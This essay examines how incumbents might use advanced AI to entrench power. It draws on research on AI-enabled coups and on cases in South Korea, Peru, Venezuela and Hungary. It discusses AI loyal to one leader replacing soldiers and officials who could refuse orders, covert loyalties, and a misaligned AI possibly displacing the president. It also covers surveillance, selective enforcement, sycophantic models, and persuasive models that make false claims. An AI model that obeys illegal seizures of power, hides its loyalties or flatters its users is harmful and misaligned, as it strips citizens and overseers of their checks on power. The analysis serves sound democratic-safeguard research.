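# Executive coups and AI: how heads of government could use AI to entrench power

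## What an executive coup is, and what has stopped them

An executive coup is a seizure of power by someone who already leads the government. The president or prime minister illegitimately removes the checks on the office, for instance by dissolving the legislature, suspending the constitution or overriding an election result. Political scientists also call this a self-coup or, in Spanish, an *autogolpe*. In a military coup, by contrast, part of the armed forces turns on the sitting government.

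No incumbent can carry out an executive coup alone. Others have to guard the doors of parliament, find the people on the arrest list, countersign the decree and keep the ministries running the next morning. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could do this work, and that the people who now do it would lose their power to stop a coup by refusing.

Their report came out in April 2025 from Forethought, a research institute where Tom Davidson is a senior research fellow. It concerns AI far more capable than anything that existed when they wrote it: systems that outdo the top human experts in strategy, persuasion, cyber offence and weapons design, and that can also run robots able to replace soldiers. By their estimate an AI company could operate between a million and ten billion copies of such a system by 2030, if it used computing power as efficiently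 as a human brain does. They treat the arrival of AI like this as plausible within five or ten years, without forecasting it, and they make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. They name three risk factors:

- Singular loyalty: AI systems openly obey one person or a small group, above the law or the institution.
- Secret loyalty: AI systems appear to serve an institution but covertly serve someone else.
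- Exclusive access: a few people have sole use of AI much more capable than anyone else has.

Davidson and colleagues think secret loyalty is mostly a danger from executives at AI companies. Singular loyalty and exclusive access suit an incumbent better, because a president can demand both openly, as commander-in-chief or on grounds of national security.

The report has no separate chapter on executive coups. It divides AI-enabled coups into two categories, those that use military AI and "conventional" coups and backsliding, and both include coups by incumbents. In one scenario, a president with sole access to the best hacking tools seizes part of a robot army and imposes martial law. In another, which involves no robots, a head of state wins landslides with AI-designed campaigns, prosecutes opponents selectively, stages a cyberattack as a pretext for emergency powers and finally dissolves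 the legislature. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 episode of a podcast on AI risk, uses a simpler division based on who seizes power. In it, Davidson and the host, Daniel Filan, discuss military, executive and corporate coups.

### Sudden seizure and slow erosion

In that interview Davidson agrees that an executive coup is the same thing as an autogolpe, but he describes a slow process. The leader packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to centralise power, until at some point observers decide that the old legal order has gone. Davidson calls it a "much more fuzzy concept" than a military coup and offers Venezuela as the best example. The 2025 report uses the term slightly differently, for the extreme end of backsliding.

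Political scientists mostly distinguish executive coups from the gradual erosion of democracy. Nancy Bermeo's 2016 article *On Democratic Backsliding* defines "backsliding" as any weakening or removal, by the state, of the institutions that sustain a democracy. Its varieties include the executive coup, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution all at once, and executive aggrandisement, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on their power one at a time, usually through legal channels such as a new statute, a referendum or a friendly court. Bermeo argues that executive coups became rarer after the Cold War while aggrandisement became more common. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman (2021) reserve "backsliding" for the incremental erosion of institutions and norms by elected governments. Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg (2019) use a wider term, "autocratization", for any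 substantial decline, fast or slow, in the institutions that electoral democracy needs. They too find that recent cases are mostly gradual and maintain an appearance of legality.

The choice of definition matters because subordinates face very different choices in each case. A sudden coup requires thousands of people to take part, on the same night, in something they can see is illegal, and each of them can refuse. Aggrandisement requires a civil servant to apply a new regulation, or a legislator to vote for a judicial retirement age, and may never involve an order that anyone would think of refusing. So if AI matters because it removes refusal, it should matter most for sudden coups and for the last violent step of gradual ones. An incumbent who proceeds slowly and legally would gain more from AI's help with strategy, law and propaganda than from its obedience. Similarly, a rule that tells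 government AI to follow the law can block an illegal order but does little about a bad statute.

### How often incumbents try

A widely quoted count, published in *The Washington Post* in January 2021, includes 148 self-coup attempts since 1946, 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies. That is about two a year worldwide, and about one every two years across all democracies. If we roughly assume an average of fifty democracies over those 75 years, each had about a one per cent chance of an attempt in any given year.

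Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, combined eight international datasets with original research and reached nearly the same total, 147 verified events from 1950 to 2022. The agreement is less solid than it looks, since the two counts cover different periods. Goldsmith also reports that scholars disagree even about where and when self-coups have happened, partly because the category overlaps with slow, half-legal takeovers. Zhu (2024) uses a different definition, counting only "autocoups" in which leaders manipulate institutions to extend their time in office.

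The better-known data on coups do not help in studying self-coups. Powell and Thyne (2011), who built one of the standard datasets, exclude events in which the chief executive stays in office, as happens in a successful self-coup. Davidson and colleagues use this dataset when they cite more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, so their figure does not include successful self-coups.

The total of 148 also does not separate successful attempts from failed ones, which would be the most useful figure. Timoneda, a political scientist who works on failed coups, estimates that about half of ordinary coups since 1946 have failed. That rate should not be applied to executive coups, because an incumbent already heads the chain of command that military plotters have to capture.

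Rich, long-established democracies have had few coups of any sort. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that they remain robust against their armies but look less robust against their own leaders. The United States may already have had an attempted executive coup. *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) classifies the storming of the Capitol in January 2021 as one.

### Why soldiers watch each other

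Davidson relies most on the account of coups by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* (2014) treats a military coup as a coordination problem. As Davidson explains it on AXRP, soldiers want above all to avoid a bloodbath among themselves, so each wants to be on the winning side. Which side wins depends on what the other soldiers do, so each soldier has to guess what the rest will do. An army may therefore defend a government it dislikes, or accept a new ruler hardly anyone wanted, because every soldier expects the others to.

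Plotters succeed when they shift that shared expectation. They seize the radio station and announce, without overdoing it, that the generals support them and the old government has fallen. Or they call the senior commanders into a room, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander sees all the others accept it. A tenth of an army can beat the rest this way if the others cannot tell what their colleagues think. Davidson and colleagues mention sixty soldiers who deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and ten who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

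An incumbent starts from the opposite position. Soldiers already expect each other to obey the president, so the president benefits if nobody speaks out, and opponents have to persuade soldiers that others will refuse. To do that, they need a public event that every soldier sees and knows the others have seen. This can be a vote in parliament, a court ruling or a general's statement on television.

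Refusal therefore has two effects, withholding labour and acting as a signal. In the paper's example, the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, only the second made a difference. President Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. The attorney general and his deputy resigned instead, but Nixon needed only one willing person, and the next official in line carried out the order that evening. The public outcry over the refusals forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor and set off the first serious moves towards impeachment. An incumbent whose AI systems could replace soldiers and officials would escape the first effect entirely, and much of the second, since nobody would have to resign.

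### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television on the night of 3 December 2024. The opposition controlled the National Assembly, and Yoon has maintained that he meant the declaration as a warning to the opposition. The military decree that followed banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and placed the press under military control. In February 2026 a Seoul court found that Yoon had sent troops to the Assembly compound to paralyse parliament and arrest leading politicians (The Korea Times, 2026, *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law*).

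South Korea's constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it. That night, at least 151 of the 300 legislators had to reach the chamber and vote to lift martial law before soldiers could stop them.

Much of the state complied. Yoon had called eleven Cabinet members to the presidential office shortly before the broadcast, and several later testified that he simply told them what he had decided, according to the Associated Press report *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026). None of the eleven stopped him. The Supreme Court found that the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, then pressed ministers to sign the decree and discussed blockading the Assembly and cutting off power and water to some news organisations, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026). Police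 closed the Assembly's gates, let some legislators through for about half an hour, then closed them again. Special forces broke windows to get into the main building.

Other people stalled. An operations officer at the Capital Defense Command held up clearance for the special forces' helicopters because nobody would tell him what the flight was for, and the first landed more than an hour after Yoon's announcement. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the same command testified that his superior ordered him to go in and bring out the legislators, but Cho told the units behind him to wait on the far side of a bridge. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that Yoon told him by telephone to help round people up, and that he did nothing about it. Kwak Jong-keun, who led the Special Warfare Command, said Yoon had ordered him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside.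 Yoon denies giving such an order, and no soldier removed a legislator.

Meanwhile, legislators climbed the fences, their staff piled furniture against the doors, and crowds outside got in the way of military vehicles. Much of this appeared live on television and on phones. At about one in the morning, all 190 members who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law, and the troops began to leave. The Cabinet lifted the decree before dawn, around six hours after martial law began.

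The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, credited the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the half-hearted way soldiers and police carried out their orders. That seems right, and "half-hearted" is the important word, because hardly anyone mutinied. People asked for paperwork, drove slowly, or waited at a bridge to see what would happen, which is roughly how Singh's soldiers behave when they do not know who will win. The vote then resolved that uncertainty. Kwak's testimony warrants some caution, because he was facing charges and had strong reason to stress his reluctance, but the timing does not depend on anyone's memory. A force that arrived an hour earlier and emptied the chamber would have prevented the vote, and slowness in the chain of command was one reason that did not happen.

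People closer to the president were less willing to refuse him. When investigators came to detain Yoon on 3 January 2025, the Presidential Security Service, which guarded him, blocked them. When they returned in much greater numbers on 15 January, most of the guards stood aside and the investigators arrested him.

Few of the criminal cases are over. Hwang (2026), in *Two years after martial law*, counts ten against Yoon. He was sentenced to life for insurrection on 19 February 2026 and has appealed. The special prosecutors are asking for the death penalty, and the appeal verdict is due on 26 January 2027. A seven-year sentence, in part for using the bodyguard to obstruct his arrest, became final in July. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court reduced another sentence from 30 years to 23, for sending drones into North Korea to provoke a response and create a pretext for martial law. The same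 ruling cut the former defence minister's term to 23 years and the former military counterintelligence chief's to ten, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The High Court had sentenced Han, the former prime minister, to 15 years. In November the Supreme Court agreed that his conduct after the declaration amounted to taking part in the insurrection, but it cleared him over what he did before it and sent the case back to the High Court.

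Because of these sentences, a minister or general who receives a similar order now knows that obeying it can lead to prison. That threat would not deter an AI system, though its developers could train it to refuse such orders.

### Peru, 1992 and 2022

Peru has had one self-coup that succeeded and another, thirty years later, that failed. On 5 April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori announced that he was dissolving Congress, suspended the constitution and began purging the judiciary. The heads of the armed forces had agreed beforehand. Troops surrounded Congress and the main court building, and polls over the following days showed that large majorities supported the coup. Members of the closed Congress later met in private and swore in the vice-president as the lawful president, but the army ignored them. In November a group of officers tried to overthrow Fujimori and failed. Foreign pressure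 led to an elected constituent assembly, but Fujimori stayed in power until 2000.

On 7 December 2022 President Pedro Castillo announced much the same programme, hours before Congress was due to vote on his impeachment. His attempt lasted about two hours. Ministers resigned one after another, and the armed forces and the police said jointly that they would not support a breach of the constitution. Congress brought its vote forward and removed Castillo, and his own police escort detained him on the way to the Mexican embassy.

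Castillo's coup attempt failed in 2022 because nobody with a weapon obeyed him. Refusing was easy because he was obviously going to lose. He was unpopular, had no majority in Congress and had not secured the army's support. In 1992 officers had the same constitutional grounds for refusing Fujimori, but most obeyed because he was popular and his commanders were already committed. Subordinates' willingness to refuse seems to depend at least as much on the leader's chances as on their respect for the law, and it has been weakest when the leader looked likely to win.

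## Replacing soldiers and officials with AI that obeys one leader

Castillo and Yoon depended on people who refused or stalled. Davidson and colleagues argue that a leader with sufficiently advanced AI would not have to. Their reasoning comes down to five claims:

1. Every ruler, dictators included, needs other people to fight, administer and produce.
2. Those people sometimes refuse orders, leak them or stall.
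3. Advanced AI could do their work.
4. Whoever deploys the AI can choose whose orders it follows.
5. An incumbent who controls that choice therefore escapes the check that people's refusal provides.

Historical evidence supports the claims that leaders depend on soldiers and officials and that these people sometimes refuse orders. The claim that AI could do all their work is a forecast. The claim about loyalties is the most open to dispute, because governments usually buy AI that a company has already trained. Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. They expect pressure, especially in the army and the civil service, for systems that also follow the law and ethical norms. They worry that this pressure will fail and governments will end up with singularly loyal AI. Developers can train an AI system to obey and then copy it, whereas a leader has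 to earn and keep a soldier's allegiance.

A leader still depends on other people's cooperation after a coup. Davidson mentions on AXRP that a military government in Ghana handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with its rule, and the country could not function without their cooperation. A ruler with enough AI could replace people who went on strike, and later the allies who had helped in the coup.

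### Why a government might deploy such AI

A president might want obedient AI even without planning a coup, because it would carry out ordinary policy with less argument. A president also has the standing to demand it. Davidson imagines a president doing so during a period of tension with China, arguing that military AI should obviously follow the commander-in-chief and that nobody has ever expected a drone to check whether an order is legal. Critics object that this would make a coup easy, but the president openly overcomes their opposition, as he or she has done with critics before.

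Leaders also have a reason to hold back, since their successors would inherit the obedient AI. Davidson and colleagues point out that most US presidents followed George Washington in declining a third term, and that the Senate has kept the filibuster, which lets a minority block bills, although a simple majority could abolish it. Concern about successors would do little to restrain a leader who does not expect to have one.

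Even well-meaning designers would struggle to specify what the AI should do instead. Laws, instructions and moral norms conflict, and in a constitutional crisis the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is. The AI may also know too little about recent events to judge, and people could deceive it with false reports more easily than they could deceive an officer who can watch the news. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders, although nobody designed them to support a coup.

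Crises would leave less time to settle any of this. Armed forces that fear falling behind a rival may deploy robots before anyone has decided whom the robots should obey. During a pandemic or political unrest, a president could use emergency powers to deploy AI in civilian ministries with little oversight.

Davidson and colleagues describe how a head of government might replace civilian officials with AI. A popular president announces that AI will take over work throughout the executive branch, and that it will prioritize presidential directives and make only minimal legal checks. The press protests and officials resign, but the president replaces staff with loyal AI systems anyway, and the courts allow it under pressure. Resignations like those that hurt Nixon would also open posts for the AI to fill. The scenario assumes that the courts give way, so it describes a country whose other checks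 have already weakened. Davidson and colleagues worry most about automation in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

Opponents with equally good AI could not easily undo this replacement. As Davidson says on AXRP, the government controls the robots, and its agencies hold the legal powers. Opponents could use their AI to analyse decisions and recommend alternatives, but not to issue permits or command the government's drones.

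### How automation changes the odds

Replacing even some of the people needed to carry out an order could make it more likely to go through. Suppose an order needs 100 people, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 100 comply is about 0.6 per cent (0.95 to the power of 100). If AI does most of the work and only five people still have to take part, the chance rises to about 77 per cent. If copies of one AI system do everything, there is in effect a single decision, because copies with the same training will mostly respond alike. With the same 5 per cent chance of refusal, the order goes through 95 per cent of the time.

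The figure of 0.6 per cent greatly overstates the protection that people provide, because few orders need everyone to comply. If an order needs any 90 of the 100 people, it succeeds about 99 per cent of the time on the same assumptions. Nixon needed only one official willing to carry out his order. The protection depends on how many people hold posts that a leader cannot bypass, like the officer in Seoul who held up clearance for the helicopters. An incumbent would gain most by automating those posts.

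Soldiers' refusals are also correlated, because soldiers watch each other. If they all copied each other, 100 soldiers would in effect make one decision, and the chance of compliance would again be 95 per cent. Correlation can also hurt a leader, as Castillo found, and if one of a set of identical AI systems refused, the rest would too. But a parliamentary vote or a court ruling can change soldiers' minds overnight, whereas the response of identical AI systems would depend largely on training that ended before the crisis began.

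A real automated force would be less uniform than this. Davidson expects hundreds of different AI systems to run hundreds of kinds of equipment, and he calls replacing each soldier with one robot a simplification. But Davidson suggests that a leader could need the loyalty of only 10 per cent of the force if the other 90 per cent default to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis. Designers might choose that default because stopping when authority is in dispute looks cautious. Inaction worked against Yoon because he needed soldiers to empty the chamber before the vote. If a loyal tenth could have done that alone, inaction by everyone else would have helped him.

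Davidson thinks a president with a robot army would use as little force as possible to keep looking legitimate, and would avoid a massacre. The president would send drones to clear a protest, ignore a few checks on presidential power, and dismiss or jail anyone who refused to cooperate. Each step that met no resistance would make it clearer who was in charge.

### Checking officials' work against the president's wishes

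Robot armies of this kind do not exist yet. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes a version that needs only current AI or modest improvements on it. He starts from the unitary executive theory, the view in US constitutional law that the president controls the whole executive branch. He argues that no president has ever been able to do this in practice, because one person cannot supervise nearly three million employees, and career officials can delay a directive, misread it or never learn what the president wants.

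The White House could train a model, which Rozenshtein nicknames "TrumpGPT", on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts. Agencies could then run their memos and recommendations through it to see how well they match the president's likely preferences. The model could also produce a presidential "opinion" on questions no president has time for, such as wetland permits or organic food labels. Staff would periodically show the president a sample of its decisions and use the president's corrections to keep it accurate.

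Rozenshtein discussed the idea in December 2025 with another law professor, Jack Goldsmith (not the Goldsmith who counted self-coups), in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Rozenshtein compared the model to an oracle that officials would have to consult before adopting a policy. He said it would be easy even now to build a model that scores every asylum application, and that each president could set it to reject or accept nearly everyone.

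In this version, officials keep their jobs but lose much of their discretion. This would do little to help a president enforce a flagrantly illegal order, since a person would still have to carry it out and could refuse. But it would remove quieter resistance, such as delaying orders or conveniently misreading them, so it suits executive aggrandisement better than a sudden coup.

Rozenshtein's real-world example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in early 2025. He says DOGE used Meta's AI model Llama 2 to sort replies to an email that offered federal staff deferred resignation. A later email asked staff what they had done that week, and he says DOGE used AI to judge from their answers whose work was "mission critical".

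News reports about the later email support a weaker claim. NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers* cites three sources who said that DOGE was expected to feed the answers into a language model. Musk denied it, writing "No LLM needed here" (quoted in Baio, *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees’s responses*). In December Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that he did not know how far DOGE had got.

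The episode is a better example of resistance. The Defense Department, the FBI and the director of national intelligence told their staff not to answer, and the State Department said it would reply for its employees. By Monday personnel offices were saying that replies were voluntary, although Musk renewed his threat of dismissal hours later. The president had appointed the heads of these agencies himself, and nobody had asked them to do anything plainly illegal.

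In April, Reuters cited unnamed sources in reporting that DOGE was using AI to scan staff communications at the Environmental Protection Agency for hostility to Trump, according to Fortune's *Musk’s DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment* (2025). The agency said it was exploring AI but denied using it for personnel decisions, according to ZME Science's *Federal workers say they’re being watched by AI*. Current language models could easily do such scanning, whether or not DOGE did. Officials who suspect that software is reading their messages may stop messaging colleagues to find out who else objects to an order.

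### Can AI learn what a president wants?

Goldsmith doubts that a model trained on Trump's preferences would serve him better than officials do. He cites a US attack on a boat off Venezuela in September 2025, in which the commander ordered a second strike that Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein concedes that Trump's preferences are unstable. He guesses that Trump would have wanted the second strike as long as it brought no bad publicity, which neither a person nor a machine could have been sure of.

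His answer is that the AI only has to reflect the president's wishes better than existing officials do. He expects it to add most in remote parts of the bureaucracy that no political appointee is watching, and least in high-profile cases, where the president's own people are already paying attention. That is a good reply for routine policy, but it does not cover a coup, which consists of rare, high-profile decisions. In a coup, however, the leader can give the order himself, so the AI only has to obey. Goldsmith's doubt is therefore a much stronger objection to the oracle than to singular loyalty.

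Goldsmith is also sceptical that the US government could build such a system within three to five years. DOGE's record supports his view. ProPublica obtained the code of an AI tool that DOGE had used to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and experts found that it relied on older, general-purpose models unsuited to the task. Rozenshtein accepts that the full version might take a long time, but says that making a president even 10 per cent more powerful would matter a great deal.

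Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the bigger change would be in how information reaches the president. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), he imagines a single model in the Oval Office that gathers information from the agencies, with separate AI agents for subjects such as defence and the treasury. A president with this model would rely less on officials to learn what the government was doing. Officials who get their way by controlling what reaches the president would lose influence, though the model would not make anyone obey. DiNapoli also warns about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users. Castillo badly misjudged his support in 2022, and a model that flatters could lead another president to make the same mistake.

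### Secrecy, speed and hidden responsibility

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes four structural risks of handing government work to AI. One is that AI may resist unlawful or unpopular orders less than human officials do. Federal employees have their own moral and political commitments, US law protects them if they refuse to break the law, and a later administration may prosecute them if they do break it. AI systems have none of these incentives by default, and the paper predicts that developers will optimise them for obedience unless the law requires otherwise.

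Replacing people with AI also makes a leader's abuses less likely to be exposed. Insiders revealed the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. Engineers will build government AI to keep secrets, so officials may give it their most controversial work. Much of what the public knows about Yoon's orders comes from testimony by people who received them. If AI had received the orders instead, investigators would have needed its logs. The logs could be better evidence than a general's memory if someone outside the president's control keeps them.

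AI could also act faster than courts can respond. An injunction is useless once the harm is done, and suing the federal government afterwards is difficult.

Finally, AI could hide who is responsible. An AI agent could hack a rival politician without revealing that it worked for the government. The victim would not know whom to sue, and soldiers deciding whether to back the president would not know what the president had done.

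A president could act quickly and secretly, and hide who was responsible, with a fast, discreet AI system that follows ordinary instructions, even if it had no special loyalty to the president.

### Could a leader trust it?

An incumbent who relied on AI for a coup would be taking a large risk, because developers cannot yet reliably ensure that an AI system has the goals they intended (the alignment problem). Goldsmith raised this with Rozenshtein, who replied that his argument requires only that AI be better aligned with the president than human officials are.

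Davidson replied on AXRP that a president who knew the AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it control of an army, but one who wrongly thought it was loyal might go ahead. The coup would still happen, and the AI might later displace the president. Davidson accepts that if everyone knew the alignment problem was unsolved, solving it would make such coups more likely. So widespread, well-founded distrust of AI offers some protection.

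Davidson and colleagues think armies are unlikely to train AI specifically for coups. More probably, armies will train it to follow orders in general, and nobody will be sure whether it would follow them in a coup. That uncertainty protects against a coup only if the leader can't find out how the AI would behave. Sounding out a general risks exposure, but a leader who could privately run the army's AI through thousands of simulated coups would face less risk, as long as nobody else read the logs. With enough computing power, the leader could also search for a justification that the AI would accept, such as a legal loophole that human officers would not take seriously.

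### How far automation has gone

In May 2026 O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that AI had not yet fundamentally transformed the executive branch, and that governments adopt software slowly and clumsily. AI has since spread further in routine work. By September nearly 200 AI agents were running autonomously at the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US armed forces (Konkel 2026, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*). The federal personnel office has urged agencies to use AI to speed up hiring (Robles 2026, *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI*).

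Meanwhile, many federal employees have left through deferred resignation. Agencies replaced 20,600 of them, according to an analysis covered by Newhouse (2026) in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*. The personnel office disputed the findings and said the same analysis showed about 85 per cent of the departures had gone unfilled. Together, those figures imply that roughly 137,000 people left.

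An IT official at the Agriculture Department said in October that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop to oversee what the AI does, according to Will's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026). Human oversight can therefore disappear for lack of staff, without any plan to make AI loyal to the president. Before the 2024 election, however, Musk suggested that AI could do government workers' jobs, according to a source in Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Musk’s DOGE using AI to snoop on U.S. federal workers, sources say* (2025).

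Few people in these jobs could stop a coup, and the military is further from replacing the soldiers who could. Davidson and colleagues note that existing military AI is designed to follow instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. Rozenshtein points to an AI-controlled F-16 that has fought human pilots in mock dogfights, and to the Pentagon's detailed procedures for developing autonomous lethal weapons. But no army has robots that could clear a parliament building, as Yoon allegedly wanted his special forces to do.

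AI has already reduced the number of people needed for some military tasks. According to Rozenshtein, 20 people using Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analysing video, can do work that once took 2,000. With a smaller staff, there are fewer people who might see who is under surveillance and object.

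## Using AI to weaken courts, opponents and elections

An incumbent does not need robots, or many flagrantly illegal orders, to become very hard to remove. Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Viktor Orbán in Hungary each came to power in a fair election, then used legislation, appointments and referendums to weaken the institutions that might have stopped them. Davidson and colleagues cite both countries as examples of backsliding in relatively mature democracies, and argue that AI would make such backsliding easier.

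### How Venezuela and Hungary backslid

Chávez began with the legislature. In 1999, his first year in office, voters approved an assembly to write a new constitution, and his supporters won more than 90% of its seats. The assembly pushed aside the existing Congress and drafted a constitution that lengthened the presidential term and allowed immediate re-election.

Chávez took control of Venezuela's Supreme Court in 2004. Military and business leaders had deposed him for two days in April 2002, and that August the court cleared four officers accused of taking part, according to FindLaw's *Court Packing in Venezuela*. During a fight over a referendum to recall him, Chávez signed a law that enlarged the court from 20 justices to 32, according to Human Rights Watch's *Court Packing Law Threatens Venezuelan Democracy* (2004). The constitution required a two-thirds vote of the National Assembly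 to impeach a justice, but the new law let a simple majority annul a justice's appointment, partly on grounds that Human Rights Watch called entirely subjective. Human Rights Watch expected the main target to be the chamber that heard electoral disputes. The electoral council had already disqualified hundreds of thousands of signatures on the recall petition.

Chávez won the recall vote. The opposition boycotted the 2005 legislative election, so his allies won every seat, and a 2009 referendum abolished term limits. Corrales (2015), in *The Authoritarian Resurgence*, calls the method "autocratic legalism": the use, abuse and disuse of law to disempower anyone able to block the leader. He argues that the government grew more authoritarian partly because the ruling party was becoming less able to win elections. That decline continued under Nicolás Maduro, who took over when Chávez died in 2013.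 The opposition won two-thirds of the Assembly in 2015, and the packed court blocked nearly everything it passed. In 2024 the electoral council declared Maduro re-elected without publishing results from individual polling stations, while tally sheets the opposition had collected showed him losing heavily.

US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. In September the US government still considered Venezuela unready for a democratic election, according to *Sin elecciones a la vista* (Rey Maté 2026). The opposition leader María Corina Machado then returned, which added to the pressure for a vote (La República 2026, *El líder venezolano se compromete a celebrar elecciones mientras Machado ejerce presión*). On 29 October Rodríguez promised elections under a renewed electoral authority but set no date (Martinez 2026, *Venezuela Promises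 Vote but Names No Date*). In November she told The New Yorker that she had never wished to take part in elections, then answered "I don't know" when asked about running (Mann 2026, *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open*).

Orbán moved faster because he started with a larger majority. In 2010 his party, Fidesz, won 53 per cent of the vote and two-thirds of the seats, enough to amend the constitution alone. Within two years it had rewritten the rules for choosing constitutional judges, enlarged the constitutional court from 11 members to 15 and restricted what the court could review. In the same period it filled the media regulator with its own nominees and passed a new constitution without opposition votes. It also cut the judicial retirement age from 70 to 62, which forced out about a tenth of the country's judges. A new electoral law helped Fidesz keep two-thirds of the seats in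 2014 with about 45 per cent of the vote. Businessmen friendly to the government bought much of the press, and from 2020 the government ruled partly by decree under successive states of emergency.

According to Carothers's *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (2026), Fidesz designed this system to outlast its time in office. Orbán lost the April 2026 election, and Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, won 71 per cent of the seats. Tisza is using its own constitutional majority to dismantle the system (OSW, *Magyar's first 100 days in office*, 2026). It has closed an office that Fidesz set up to intimidate non-governmental organisations. It has also removed Orbán's appointees, including the country's president (Heitzer, *Ungarn*, 2026). Many Hungarians support the effort, though analysts quoted in Hanson's *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* (2026) warn of a backlash.

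Recovery from autocratic capture may not last. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?*, cites research finding that ninety per cent of democracies that recovered in the past thirty years had another autocratic episode within five years.

### Enforcing the law against chosen people

Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Davidson and colleagues argue that cheap AI labour would remove this limit, so a leader could watch far more people and enforce laws selectively against opponents.

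Rozenshtein describes a slightly different use of AI, "perfect enforcement", in which the government pursues every violation of a law. The United States has thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, so officials have to choose which violations to pursue. In his example, a president orders an AI system that identifies every visa overstay and automatically starts a case against each person. Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor violations, so enforcing everything would punish people more than Congress intended. Rozenshtein thinks the courts might accept it because a system that treats identical violations identically could look fairer than human officials.

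Perfect enforcement would punish an incumbent president's supporters along with everyone else. The president would gain more from a system that detected everyone's violations but let the president decide whom to prosecute. Selective prosecution would undermine the argument that AI enforcement is fair, but US courts presume that they cannot review a decision not to enforce a law, so the president's friends would be fairly safe.

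Chávez's government did a crude version of this without AI. After the recall campaign, the names of people who had signed the public petition circulated in a searchable voter database called Maisanta. Hsieh, Miguel, Ortega and colleagues (2011), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, matched the database to household surveys and found that after its release, signers' earnings fell by about 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. AI could guess at people's political views from their messages and movements, even if they had been careful not to sign anything.

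There is also evidence that AI surveillance reduces protest. Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that conditions that would normally encourage protest then led to less of it in places that had bought more of the technology. China was already an autocracy, so this is better evidence about keeping power than about dismantling a democracy.

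### Emergencies and secrecy

In theory, emergency powers usually lapse because emergencies end. Rozenshtein argues that AI could make these powers permanent by giving foreign adversaries a constant ability to attack power grids, banks and water systems. A crisis might last 48 hours, but the surveillance the president introduced in response would remain. The president might also use their own AI to assess the threats and help determine what counts as an emergency. US presidents already operate under more than 40 continuing national emergencies, and Orbán declared successive emergencies without needing AI, so AI would strengthen a habit that governments already have.

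Rozenshtein also borrows the term "double black box" from the law professor Ashley Deeks. The term means that even an AI system's designers may be unable to explain its decisions, and that classification hides those decisions from Congress and the courts. He imagines a military AI that detects an intrusion into the electrical grid before dawn and disables foreign military networks within three minutes. The president learns of it at breakfast, and congressional leaders later that day. The example shows how Congress could lose control of military action, but the president loses control too. Secrecy and speed would help an incumbent only if the incumbent had chosen the AI's instructions beforehand.

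### Propaganda and persuasion

Rozenshtein thinks a president could use AI to flood public debate with personalised messages. In his scenario, after a scandal breaks in 2027, a parent worried about crime sees fake local statistics, while a neighbour who cares about civil liberties reads about a partisan witch hunt. He argues that US law would allow this because the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech. He cites the Chinese company GoLaxy as an existing example. Its leaked documents describe a system that monitors millions of posts a day and generates tailored replies.

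*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. The model optimised most heavily for persuasion moved people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point, which counts against Rozenshtein's emphasis on personalised messages. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked much better, although the more persuasive models also made more false claims.

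Changing people's minds about candidates is harder. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about ten points.

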